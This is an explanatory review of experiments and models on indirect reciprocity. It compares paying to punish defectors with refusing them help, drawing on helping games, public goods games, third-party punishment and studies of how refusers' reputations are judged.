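# Punishing defectors or withholding cooperation from them: what experiments on indirect reciprocity have found

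## What is the difference between punishing a defector and withholding cooperation?

Indirect reciprocity means treating a person according to how that person has treated others. Suppose a woman at a weekly market sees a stallholder sell a stranger a watch he knows is broken. He has done nothing to her. She can punish him by giving up her afternoon to report him to the market's manager, who fines him. Or she can withhold cooperation by refusing him a lift when his van breaks down a week later and he asks her for one. Reporting him takes her time and his money. Refusing the lift takes nothing from her, and even saves her petrol, but leaves him without help he would otherwise have had.

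Game theorists call the report to the manager *costly punishment*, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another person's. Refusing the lift is *withholding*, which means declining to help or cooperate with someone because of their past behaviour. The target in both cases is a *defector*, someone who does not help or contribute when the game allows it.

Punishing a defector and withholding cooperation from him are both indirect reciprocity when the person responding acts on what he did to somebody else. Most writing on indirect reciprocity starts with helping, which Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, describe as "I help you and somebody else helps me". But Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, argue that punishment is also a form of reciprocity rather than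 a separate route to cooperation. It is direct reciprocity if I punish you for defecting on me, and indirect if I punish you for defecting on others. On that view, punishing and withholding are two ways to promote cooperation, and it makes sense to ask which works better.

### What each response costs, and to whom

Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example in which one person, the donor, can help or punish another, the recipient. If the donor helps, the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 2. If the donor punishes, the donor loses 0.5 and the recipient loses 2.

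| The donor | Donor's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| withholds help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| punishes | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

Withholding help costs the donor nothing, but the pair misses out on the gain of 1 that help would have created. Punishing forgoes that gain too and destroys a further 2.5. Punishing costs the donor 0.5, which is less than helping costs, so a donor who would otherwise have helped saves money by either withholding or punishing. Punishing leaves the donor worse off only in comparison with doing nothing.

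The two responses also look different to an onlooker. A donor who refuses a defector on principle and a donor who refuses everybody out of greed both keep their money. An onlooker can tell them apart only by knowing the recipient's record as well as the donor's and taking it into account. People who judge by *image scoring* look only at how often someone has helped, while people who judge by *standing* do not hold refusing a defector against anyone. Punishment is harder to mistake for greed, since a person out to maximise income would not spend 0.5 to get nothing back. But Sigmund, in *Punish or perish?* (2007), a review of the experiments, mentions free riders who paid to fine other players, including cooperators. An onlooker who does not know the target's record therefore cannot tell whether a fine was meant as justice or spite.

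### The basic games

In the *helping game*, the experimenter repeatedly draws random pairs from a group and makes one person the donor. The donor sees some information about the recipient's past choices and decides whether to help. The two are unlikely to meet again with the roles reversed, and in some versions the rules prevent it, so the recipient has little or no chance to repay the favour. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an early version with Swiss students in which helping cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4, the same ratio as in the table.

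If everyone helps, a person who is donor once and recipient once loses 1 by helping and gains 2 from being helped, for a total of 1. A defector whom the others still help gets 2, and so does better than a helper. The defector gets 0 if all the others withhold help and −2 if they all punish. But either response can make helping the better choice even if only some donors join in. If a share *p* of donors withhold and the rest help, the defector expects 2(1 − *p*), which falls below the helper's 1 once more than half of donors withhold. If that share punish instead, the defector expects 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, which falls below 1 once more than a quarter of donors punish. The simplest argument for punishment is therefore that the same number of people can deter defection more strongly.

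The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. In Sigmund's version, six players get $10 each and choose whether to put it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, including any who contributed nothing. If all contribute, each ends with $30, and if nobody does, each keeps $10. But each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to its contributor. If five contribute and one keeps the $10, the $50 pool becomes $150 and each player receives $25, so the free rider ends with $35.

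Experimenters often add a second stage in which players can pay to fine one another. At the rate in the table, where paying 0.5 removes 2, a $6 fine costs the punisher $1.50 and leaves the free rider with $29, a dollar less than contributing would have earned. Players can't withhold cooperation from the free rider alone, because keeping their own $10 in the next round hurts the four other contributors just as much. To study withholding in a group project, researchers have to add a helping game in which members can refuse to help a particular person.

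The *third-party punishment game* adds an onlooker, like the one in the market. In the best-known version, from Fehr and Fischbacher's *Third party punishment and social norms* (2004), one player holds 100 points and may give up to half of them to a second player, who has none. A third player watches with 50 points of their own, and each point they spend removes 3 from the first player. If the first player gives nothing and the onlooker spends 10, the three finish with 70, 0 and 40, so the punishment leaves the onlooker poorer without helping the victim. Fehr and Fischbacher also ran a version in which the first two players could cooperate or defect. The same logic applies to the numbers in the table, where a donor who refuses to help saves 1 but loses 2 if an onlooker spends 0.5 on punishment, and so ends up worse off than if they had helped.

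The responses an experiment can detect depend largely on the game it uses. Players in a standard helping game can withhold help but not punish, while players in a public goods game with fines or a third-party game can punish but can't withhold cooperation from one person. When punishment is the only way to respond to a defector, frequent punishment is weak evidence that people would choose it over withholding cooperation.

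### Victims, bystanders and a phrase with two meanings

In the public goods game, unlike in the woman's report at the market, the punisher is a victim of the offence. A free rider in Sigmund's example costs every other member $5, since each gets $25 instead of $30. A fine from one of them is therefore *second-party punishment*, whereas *third-party punishment* comes from someone the offence did not harm. Much of the famous evidence concerns second-party punishment. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, for example, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that subjects fined free riders heavily although it brought them no material benefit. A victim may punish out of anger about the lost $5, but an onlooker who has lost nothing needs some other reason to pay, so results about victims do not necessarily apply to bystanders.

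The vocabulary makes this harder than it needs to be. "Indirect punishment" has two established meanings, and they are close to opposites.

Panchanathan and Boyd, in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), use "punishment" to mean withholding help. Group members refuse to help someone who did not contribute, and they are better off for refusing. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach also count refusing help as punishment in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016). They staged littering at German railway stations and called it direct punishment when a passenger told the litterer off, and indirect punishment when a passenger declined to help her pick up books she had dropped.

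Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) use "indirect punishment" in the opposite sense in *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers*. They mean third-party punishment, in which a player pays 50 units of experimental money to hurt a stranger who has been unkind to others. "Indirect" here means that the punisher was not the victim of the offence, whereas for Panchanathan and Boyd it describes the means of punishment. So "indirect punishment costs the punisher nothing" is true in Panchanathan and Boyd's sense but false in Ule and colleagues' sense.

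Recent papers still use "indirect punishment" for different things. Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, define it as punishing a defector who harmed someone else. They give refusal to cooperate as a well-documented example, but in their model punishers pay to impose fines. Molho, Tybur and colleagues, in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, use the term for gossip and social exclusion. Readers therefore need to check in each paper whether the punisher pays to punish.

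### The second-order free-rider problem

Who pays matters because punishing is itself a contribution to the public good, and people can free-ride on it. This has been a difficulty for the theory of punishment for decades. In the six-player example, one contributor spends $1.50 to fine the free rider and ends the round with $23.50, while the four other contributors spend nothing and end with $25. If the fine works and the free rider contributes next time, all five contributors gain equally.

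Henrich and Boyd, in *Why people punish defectors* (2001), describe *second-order free riders* as people who cooperate in the main activity but don't punish defectors. Because they avoid the losses that come with punishing, they earn more than punishers do. If people tend to copy whoever earns the most, punishers become rarer until there are too few to deter anyone.

Sigmund explains how cooperation sustained by punishment can break down. If everybody contributes and is willing to punish, there is nobody to punish, so a newcomer who contributes but would never punish does as well as the rest. Such newcomers can spread by chance. If a few defectors then appear, the punishers lose some of their payoff by punishing them, and the newcomers do better. Punishment is also hard to establish in a population of defectors. A lone punisher who meets 99 defectors once each loses 0.5 each time, or 49.5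 in all, while each defector loses only 2. Non-punishers could be punished as well, but then someone would have to punish those who fail to do that, which raises the same problem again.

Withholding help reverses the incentive to leave sanctioning to others. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, people first decide whether to contribute to a group project and then, over many periods, take turns at needing help. "Shunners" contribute and refuse to help anyone in bad standing, while "Cooperators" contribute and help everyone. The Cooperators fall behind because they use up resources each time they help a person in bad standing, and the Shunners do not. When people occasionally fail to help by accident, Shunners save more resources by refusing to help them, whereas punishers have to use up more resources to punish them.

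This probably removes most of the problem, but not all of it. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that every member knows every other member's history, and they call the assumption essential. Their model also leaves out possible drawbacks of refusing. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that people who withhold help may damage their reputation or break a norm of helping. A comment on the model in *Nature* expressed doubt in its title, *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* A narrower claim does hold, which is that refusing to help a known defector requires no immediate sacrifice, whereas punishing one does.

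### Four things "sustains cooperation" can mean

Researchers say of both responses that they sustain cooperation, and they may have any of four results in mind.

The most common measure of success is a higher rate of cooperation, meaning that people help more often or pay more into the pool. Another is a higher average payoff for the group after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished, which economists call *efficiency*. These two can move in opposite directions. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) first ran 320 versions of the game, half of them with punishment. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when nobody contributes and 1 is the payoff when everybody contributes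 fully.

A response may also benefit the people who use it, which matters because they are unlikely to keep it up at a loss. In the experiment by Ule and colleagues, real punishment changed earnings much more than it changed the cooperation rate. Donors could help, do nothing or hurt. In one version hurting was symbolic and took nothing from the recipient, and in the other it took 250 units. Donors helped about equally often in both, 60.0% and 61.2% of the time. With symbolic punishment, defectors earned 20.96 units a round, against 13.28 for people who rewarded helpers and never punished. With real punishment, defectors earned less than those people, 10.20 against 14.50, although with only eight groups this difference was just short of statistical significance. The punishers averaged 6.4. They made defection less profitable, but the benefit went to people who left the punishing to them,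 much as the second-order problem predicts.

The last meaning is stability over time. In experiments, this means that cooperation does not decline over the rounds. In theory, it usually means *evolutionary stability*, where a rare person who departs from a rule that nearly everyone follows does worse than the rest. Stability is desirable only if the behavior that lasts is good. In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, universal defection is also stable under any social norm. Panchanathan and Boyd found that the threat of exclusion can keep a group contributing to a project even when its members put in more than they get out, as long as each would lose more by being excluded than by contributing.

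## Does withholding help from defectors sustain cooperation?

In the earliest experiments on indirect reciprocity, players could respond to a defector only by refusing to help. The idea came from computer simulations published by Nowak and Sigmund in 1998, in which agents who helped only those with good records eventually took over the population. For refusal to work the same way among people, donors must help helpers more than they help defectors, by enough to make helping worth its cost.

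Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested whether donors discriminate among recipients. The 79 players were in groups of ten (one group had nine), and over six rounds each player was a donor six times and a recipient six times. Players knew each other only by number, and a public screen showed a score for how often the recipient had helped so far. Recipients who got help had significantly higher scores than those who were refused.

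Wedekind and Milinski did not report how large the difference was, but a later replication did. In *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020) ran a similar game with 60 players in London, where a donor could give up 50p to give the recipient £2. A player's score was the number of times they had helped minus the number of times they had refused, over their last five decisions. Recipients who got help scored on average 0.92 above their group's mean for the round, and those who did not scored 0.46 below it. Helping once instead of refusing raises a score by two points, so the gap of 1.38 is equivalent to changing about two-thirds of one decision.

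The effect is modest and a bit fragile. Russell and colleagues left out 11 players who always or never helped, and the effect was not significant in a second analysis of the same data that included them. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Russell and colleagues also count nine earlier experiments with the same basic game, all of which found that donors respond to records.

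In the London game, players who gave more often earned less (a correlation of −0.52). This was partly luck, because the computer assigned roles at random, and players who were donors more often had more chances to spend and fewer to receive. But players with good records at the end had not earned more either. Russell and colleagues suggest that twelve rounds were too few for generosity to raise a player's earnings.

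### What changes when donors can see records

Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, used a longer game in which donors saw the recipient's last six decisions, with a control treatment in which they saw none. Many donors who saw records followed a rough norm for how often a recipient should have helped in the past. These norms became similar within a group but differed between groups, so a recipient could have a good enough record to get help in one group but not in another. Ule and colleagues report helping rates between 50% and 85% in this experiment and Wedekind and Milinski's.

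Comparing games with and without records measures the total effect of information but can't explain it, because donors both see the recipient's record and know that later donors will see their own. A donor who helps someone with a good record may want to reward that person or to look good to later donors. Seinen and Schram found signs of both motives, since many donors considered their own record as well as the recipient's.

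Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives. They ran five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. In each of 80 periods, the computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could pay 6 points to give the other 15. At any time, only half the students had a public record, which showed donors how many times that person had helped in their last five turns as donor. The other half had a private record, which no other player could see. The halves swapped after 40 periods, as everyone knew from the start.

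A donor with a private record can't gain a reputation by helping. Engelmann and Fischbacher compare such donors to visitors who stay in a small town long enough to hear gossip about others but leave before gossip about them spreads. If these donors still favour recipients with good records, they are not doing it to improve their own. The extra help from donors with public records then measures what Engelmann and Fischbacher call *strategic reputation building*, which is helping others for the sake of one's own reputation.

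| How often donors helped | Recipient's record public | Recipient's record private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's record private | 37% | 32% |

Making the donor's record public roughly doubled helping in every session. This is probably the best estimate in these experiments of how well the threat of refusal works, because players could single out a person for refusal only when that person's record was public. The same students played under both conditions, so the difference can't come from one group being kinder.

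Donors with private records did discriminate. According to the 2008 working-paper version by Engelmann and Fischbacher, these donors never helped recipients who had helped zero times or once in five turns, and when the recipient had helped twice, they helped less than 10% of the time. Such poor records were rare, though. Only 13 decisions in the main analysis involved a recipient who had never helped in five turns, and 12 of those involved the same person.

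Donors with private records helped recipients with public records only five percentage points more often than recipients they knew nothing about. Using recipients' records mostly changed whom these donors helped and added little to the total amount of help. Most of the rise in helping came from people protecting their own records. When neither side had a public record, donors still helped in 32% of decisions, which neither reputation nor reward can explain. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that altruism or a wish to raise the total payoff may account for this.

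A dislike of inequality doesn't explain why donors discriminated when they had nothing to gain. Up to a record of four helps in five, players with better records also earned more, yet donors still favoured them. Engelmann and Fischbacher prefer a theory by the economist David Levine in which people care more about others who seem altruistic. They also concede that some donors may have wanted to look good to the experimenter, or may have carried over habits from ordinary life, where somebody is usually watching.

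### One donor's decision

Engelmann and Fischbacher calculated a player's average earnings per period from keeping a given public record. Players are donors half the time and recipients the other half, so these earnings equal 7.5 points times the chance of getting help, minus 3 points times the share of turns in which the player helps. The chances of getting help in the table follow from that formula.

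| Helps in last five turns | Chance of getting help | Return per period (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

Suppose a donor's record will show four helps if she helps now and three if she refuses. Refusing saves her 6 points, but the refusal stays on her record until she has made five more decisions as donor, and in that time she can expect to be a recipient about five times. Being helped gives her 15 points, so if the worse record lowers her chance of getting help by *d* each time, she can expect to lose 5 × 15 × *d*, or 75*d* points. Helping therefore earns her more if *d* is above 6/75, or 8 percentage points, which amounts to losing more than 0.4 of a favour over the five occasions.

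If refusing would drop a player from four helps to three, her chance of being helped falls by about 22 percentage points and she loses roughly 16 points in help from others, so she should help. If she would otherwise have a perfect record, her chance falls by only about one percentage point and she loses roughly 1 point, so she should refuse. The most profitable policy is to help four times in five, and that record was the most profitable in all five sessions.

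Many players seem to have worked this out. The most common public record was four, and the most common private record was zero. Donors with public records became more likely to help when their record was below four and less likely when it was above four. Donors with private records showed no such pattern.

In this calculation, refusing a generous person damages a donor's record as much as refusing a defector does, so a donor who cares only about money has no reason to look at the recipient's record. Yet helping is profitable because other donors do look at records and may refuse to help people with bad ones.

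### Who earned the most

Engelmann and Fischbacher classified the 80 players by two separate criteria. They called 43 players strongly strategic because they helped at least twice as often when their record was public as when it was private. Of these, 20 were "pure strategists" who never helped when their record was private. They called 39 of the 80 reciprocal because these players clearly helped people with better records more often. The table gives earnings relative to the session average, with the number of players in brackets.

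| | Reciprocal | Not reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly strategic | 1.14 (20) | 1.23 (23) |
| Weakly or not strategic | 0.69 (19) | 0.87 (18) |

Strongly strategic players earned more than the others in every session, 1.19 times the average compared with 0.78. This advantage is largely due to the design, which hid everyone's record for 40 periods, so strategic players could save money by not helping without others seeing it. They would have fewer chances to do this in a community where records are always public.

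Reciprocal players earned less than the rest, 0.92 against 1.08, although this held in only four of the five sessions and was not statistically significant. Each refusal saves 6 points, so refusing defectors can't be the reason, but reciprocal players also pay to help people with good records. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that this help brings players nothing when their own record is private, and that paying attention to other people's records distracts them from managing their own.

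In 2001, the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected to Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, arguing that players who look after their own record and ignore everyone else's could invade a population of discriminating donors and replace them. Once few donors discriminate, a good record brings little extra help, so players no longer benefit from helping others. In Zurich, 12 of the 80 players (15%) were purely strategic in this way. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that such players would eventually undermine cooperation if people copied whoever earned the most.

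On the other hand, eight of the 20 pure strategists did discriminate, so they helped to maintain the incentives they were profiting from. Only one player in the experiment helped everyone except people with poor records, whether or not the player's own record was public. This is how one might expect someone who withholds help on principle to behave, though Engelmann and Fischbacher point out that some of the four players who always helped may never have met anyone with a very poor record.

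### How long cooperation lasted

Under the theory, helping could collapse, but it did not do so within 80 periods. It stayed very stable in each half of the experiment until the last two periods. The rate was slightly lower in the second half (51%) than in the first (56%), but Engelmann and Fischbacher report in the 2004 working-paper version that the fall was not consistent across sessions.

Donors with public records helped 74% of the time on average in the first half, but only 33% and then 29% of the time in the final two periods. That was about the level of donors with private records, whose rate changed little, as one would expect if people helped largely to avoid being refused later. If anything, donors with public records kept helping for too long. With three periods left, a donor who drops from four helps to three can expect to lose only about 5 points, less than the 6 that refusing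 saves.

Cooperation was also far from complete. Each act of help creates 9 points, so if everyone had always helped, players would have earned an average of 36 francs on top of their starting money. They earned 19.36, or 54% of that, and the entire shortfall came from help that donors did not give. Making every record public would presumably lead donors to help more, but the 2004 version mentions that it could also weaken the penalty for defecting. Donors with public records discriminate less, because refusing anyone damages their own record.

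None of these experiments let players pay to harm a defector, a restriction that Ule and colleagues call arguably unrealistic. The experiments show that people discriminate in whom they help, and that public records can keep the rate of helping high for dozens of periods without fines. They can't show whether fines would have kept that rate higher or whether donors would have used them.

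## Does refusing to help a defector damage the refuser's own reputation?

Refusing to help a defector saves the cost of helping, but the refuser may get less help later, because an observer who knows only that help was refused can't tell whether the refusal was principled or greedy.

Suppose Ben has refused to help someone who always helped others. Anna knows this and refuses Ben. Clara then has to decide whether to help Anna.

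If Clara uses image scoring, she counts Anna's refusal to help Ben against her and refuses to help Anna. Dan, who judges the same way, sees this and refuses to help Clara, so Ben's one selfish act leads to a series of refusals among people who meant well. If Clara uses standing, she considers whether Ben deserved help. He didn't, so Anna keeps her good reputation, Clara helps her, and the refusals stop.

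Under image scoring, refusing Ben also harms Anna's own image, and she can lose more from this than she saves. Suppose that a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 2, that everyone uses image scoring, and that a person's image depends only on their latest decision as donor. Anna saves 1 point by refusing Ben, but her image stays bad until she is next a donor and helps. If she is equally likely to be donor or recipient each round, she can expect to be a recipient once before she is next a donor (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). She therefore misses out on 2 points on average, which leaves her 1 point worse off than if she had helped Ben. If another round follows only with probability *w*, her expected loss is 2*w*/(2 − *w*), which is more than the 1 point she saved whenever *w* is above two-thirds.

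Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, calls this strategy paradoxical because it upholds cooperation but harms the people who use it. It also brings back the second-order free-rider problem that withholding help seemed to avoid, because people who help everybody, including Ben, keep clean records and leave Anna to do the refusing.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) found in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when people sometimes make errors, but standing can. A calculation by Sigmund helps explain why. It assumes that people help only those they consider good, that one in a hundred intended favours fails, and that each person sees only a few of the others' decisions.

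- Under image scoring, a donor comes away with a good image only by meeting someone they consider good and then not slipping up. The share of good images is therefore multiplied by 0.99 at each update, and it dwindles to zero.
- Under standing, onlookers also approve when a donor refuses someone they consider bad. If a share *ε* of intended favours fails, the share of good images settles at 1/(1 + √*ε*), or about 91% here. Donors then help 90% of the time, and onlookers excuse about a tenth of the refusals.

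The calculation treats two people's opinions of a third as independent, which Sigmund concedes is not quite true.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 strategies and found only eight that keep cooperation both high and stable. All eight let people with good reputations keep them when they refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Sigmund mentions that a more tolerant version of image scoring, by the economist Ulrich Berger, can also keep cooperation stable. It looks at two past decisions and forgives a single refusal.

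### What Clara needs to know

Clara needs to know only what Anna did (*first-order information*) to use image scoring. To use standing, she also needs to know what Anna's recipient, Ben, had done before (*second-order information*). If Ben had refused somebody, Clara has to find out whether that refusal was justified, which depends on what Ben's recipient had done, and so on.

Milinski's review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* points out that a single gap in this chain can leave Clara unable to decide. A gap matters much less under image scoring, because someone with a score of +15 still looks generous if Clara has missed a few of their decisions. Many models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has a public label, good or bad, that all observers agree on. Clara then needs to know only Ben's label, but in real life someone has to work out what that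 label should be.

### The player who always said no

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested which rule people use. Twenty-three groups of seven played a helping game of 16 rounds. One member of each group had secret instructions to refuse to help every time.

Both rules tell donors to refuse this "NO-player", but only image scoring then counts the refusal against them.

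In 12 groups, players received both first-order and second-order information about recipients, and in the other 11 only first-order information. Donors who had refused the NO-player were refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The second-order information had no obvious effect, probably because all the players had watched every earlier decision.

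The refusers seem to have expected this, since they made up for refusing the NO-player by being more generous to others. They would have had little reason to do so if they had trusted the group to excuse them. Their extra generosity also used up some of what they had saved by refusing.

The test favored standing in one respect, because nobody could think that a player who never helped deserved help. But players still had to remember who had refused whom, and Milinski and colleagues suggest that standing may demand too much working memory. Their result is good evidence that justified refusal reduced the help a player received in this game, but weaker evidence that people disapprove of it, since some players may have forgotten whom the refuser had turned down.

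### Do people look behind a refusal?

Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, made the information easier to use and recorded who asked for it. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor saw the recipient's last three decisions and could give up 200 points to give the recipient 250. In 12 of the 16 groups, the donor could also click on one of these decisions to see what the recipient had known when making it, which was the last three decisions of the person they had helped or refused. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

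Donors requested information in roughly a third of their decisions. Refusals were the subject of 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost money. Donors asked most often when the recipient's record was mixed, which suggests that they used the information to decide when the record alone was inconclusive.

Some donors chose to look at the record of the person the recipient had refused to help. Swakman and colleagues estimated that the odds of these donors helping the recipient were about 16 times higher if that person had never helped in three decisions than if that person had always helped. The estimate applies only to donors who chose to look, and they presumably cared more about this information than the rest. The most common strategy was still to judge recipients by their own record alone.

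Free second-order information may also have helped sustain cooperation. Helping declined over the rounds when the information was costly or unavailable, but held up until the final rounds when it was free. But average helping rates did not differ significantly (60% with free information, 51% with costly information and 48% with none).

Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, found much less sympathy for participants who refused to help defectors. From the third period on, they automatically gave all 168 participants second-order information. Helping gave the recipient 25 units and cost the donor either 5 or 10.

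| What the recipient had last done | Donors who helped, cost 5 | Donors who helped, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 86% | 82% |
| Helped a refuser | 85% | 69% |
| Refused a helper | 47% | 47% |
| Refused a refuser | 49% | 40% |

Donors treated justified and unjustified refusers about equally badly. In the last period, Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants what they would do with each kind of recipient. Sixteen would refuse only those who had refused a helper, as the standing strategy requires, and 19 would refuse only those who had refused a refuser. Another 46 would refuse both kinds of refuser, and 48 would help everyone.

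Gaudeul and colleagues view standing more favourably because, in their evolutionary model, these four strategies can coexist and sustain cooperation. But Anna is affected by how people treat her on average, and on average the participants here gave her no credit for having a good reason to refuse. One possible explanation for the difference from Swakman and colleagues is that these participants saw only one past decision by the person refused, and a single refusal is weak evidence that someone deserved to be turned away.

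People may also learn to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016), in *The price of being seen to be just*, had Japanese students play against a computer program they believed to be other people. When students couldn't see how others treated them, they did not favour justified refusers over unjustified ones. In a second experiment, students could see how they were treated, and four of their five programmed partners followed the standing strategy. These students began to help justified refusers more often.

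### How people rate a justified refusal

A donor's decision to help depends on money as well as opinion, so some researchers have asked people directly what they think of someone who refuses. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments in Japan with 200 people each. Participants rated donors who refused a bad recipient as neither good nor bad. The ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, rather than splitting between approval and condemnation as they would have if some people used standing and others image scoring. The result was the same for stories about work, advice between neighbours and a helping game.

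Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, also varied the donor's earlier reputation. In November 2024 they collected 1,850 responses through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant read one of 18 short stories, assigned at random, so each story had about 100 readers. In one story, Alice usually covers shifts for others and her colleague Bob rarely does. Bob asks her to cover his night shift so that he can go to a concert, and she refuses although she has plenty of time. Participants rated how reliable, likeable and approachable Alice was. The stories differed in whether she agreed and in whether Alice and Bob each had a good reputation, a bad one or none, which the researchers treated as neutral.

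| Donor's reputation before | After helping anyone | After refusing someone good or neutral | After refusing someone bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Neutral | Good |
| Neutral | Good | Bad | Neutral |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Helping raised a donor's reputation by one step, unless it was already good. Refusing generally lowered it by one step, unless it was already bad, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. Anna therefore does better under this rule than under image scoring when she refuses Ben. If her reputation is good, she keeps it. If it is neutral, it stays neutral, though helping Ben would have made it good.

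Being judged neutral matters only if others treat neutral people worse than good ones. Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a population that judged people by these rules, where help was worth three times as much to the recipient as it cost the helper. When 2% of intended favours failed, most players came to help both good and neutral people, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%. With a 5% error rate and fewer random newcomers, the population got stuck on an odd strategy of helping only neutral people, and cooperation stayed at about a third.

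Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) had already proposed a similar norm in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under this norm, called "Staying", neither helping nor refusing a bad recipient changes the donor's image. The Japanese participants ignored refusals to help bad people, as Staying prescribes, but still gave credit for helping them.

These ratings are limited evidence. Nobody rated Alice before she refused, so "unchanged" means only that her rating matched the reputation the story had given her. The participants were nearly all Japanese adults, and rating Alice fairly cost them no money. The stories also told them plainly that Bob was unhelpful, which players in a real game have to notice and remember. This may be why people who rate a justified refusal as neutral can still refuse to help the refuser when money is at stake.

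### Would paying to punish be clearer?

Fining a defector is harder to mistake for greed than refusing to help, because the fine costs Anna money. Tanaka and colleagues tested this reasoning without using punishment. In another version of their game, donors who refused to give away 5 yen could then throw the money away. In the first experiment, students who refused mostly bad recipients did so 34% of the time, while students who refused nearly everyone did so less than 1% of the time. The students also gave more help to refusers who had thrown the money away than to those who had kept it. Throwing the money away can therefore protect a refuser's reputation, but it costs as much as helping.

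In their model, the signal has to cost at least as much as helping, or selfish people could get a good reputation for less. Costly punishment may not meet this requirement. If helping costs 1 and punishing costs 0.5, a selfish donor who wants a good reputation would rather fine Ben than help him. A fine then shows that Anna was willing to give up 0.5, but not that she would give up 1 to help somebody.

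Clara can tell a just fine from a spiteful one only if she has the second-order information that standing requires, and with that information she can also excuse a plain refusal. Even if she knows the fine was just, she may not give Anna much credit for it, because observers seem to find punishment a more ambiguous sign of good intentions than helping, according to *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*.

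Punishment has a clearer advantage when it is a separate decision from helping. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes a model of retaliation in which the problem of justified refusal doesn't arise, because players respond only to what others did in one of the game's two roles. The woman who reports the stallholder to the market's manager has not refused anyone help either, so her reputation as a helper doesn't suffer. But if a donor must choose between helping, doing nothing and punishing, an observer who counts only acts of help will think less of a punisher, just as they would of a refuser.

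## Do uninvolved observers pay to punish, and does it make others cooperate?

The woman at the market gives up an afternoon to report a stallholder who cheated somebody else. Whether people really do this is a separate question from whether the possibility makes stallholders more honest. Experiments have found cases where observers punish often but too lightly to make selfishness unprofitable, and cases where they hardly ever punish but fear of punishment still makes people cooperate.

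### How often observers punish, and how hard

In Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party game, an observer can spend points to take three times as many from the *dictator*, the player who decides how to divide 100 points with someone else. Twenty-two students in Zurich each played the observer once. At every transfer below an equal split, about 60% of them chose to punish. A dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, slightly more than the 50 kept by a dictator who shared equally.

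Fehr and Fischbacher also used a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each hold 10 points and either keep them or pass them to the other, who receives triple. Keeping the points, or defecting, always earns a player 10 more than passing them, but both players end with 30 if both pass and 10 if both keep. An observer with 40 points could punish either player at the same rate as before. Of 24 observers, 11 punished a player who had defected on a cooperator. Averaged over all 24, the defector lost 10 points, as much as he had gained by defecting. When both players had defected, each lost less than 2 points. The observers who punished seem to have objected mainly to exploiting a cooperator, rather than to defecting itself.

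Victims punish harder than observers do. Fehr and Fischbacher had another 94 students play the prisoner's dilemma. The students could then punish their own partner in one condition and a member of a different pair in the second. Fehr and Fischbacher matched them so that no two players could punish on each other's behalf.

| Who could punish the defector | Share who did | Average spent (points) | Defector's loss (points) |
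|---|---|---|---|
| The defector's own partner | 67% | 8.40 | 25.2 |
| An outsider, when the defector's partner had cooperated | 59% | 3.09 | 9.3 |
| An outsider, when the defector's partner had defected too | 33% | 1.43 | 4.3 |

A player gained 10 points by defecting. After punishment, including the small fines that cooperators also received, a defector ended about 13 points worse off than a cooperator if the partner could punish, but at least 2 points better off if only an outsider could. In the dictator game, recipients took away 13.6 points for every 10 by which a dictator fell short of an equal split, while outsiders took away 6.2, so dictators again lost by giving less than half only when the recipient could punish.

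This gap is hard to explain with David Levine's theory, Engelmann and Fischbacher's preferred explanation of why donors favour helpful people. If people punish because a selfish act reveals a selfish person, the victim and the outsider have learned the same thing about the dictator and should punish equally.

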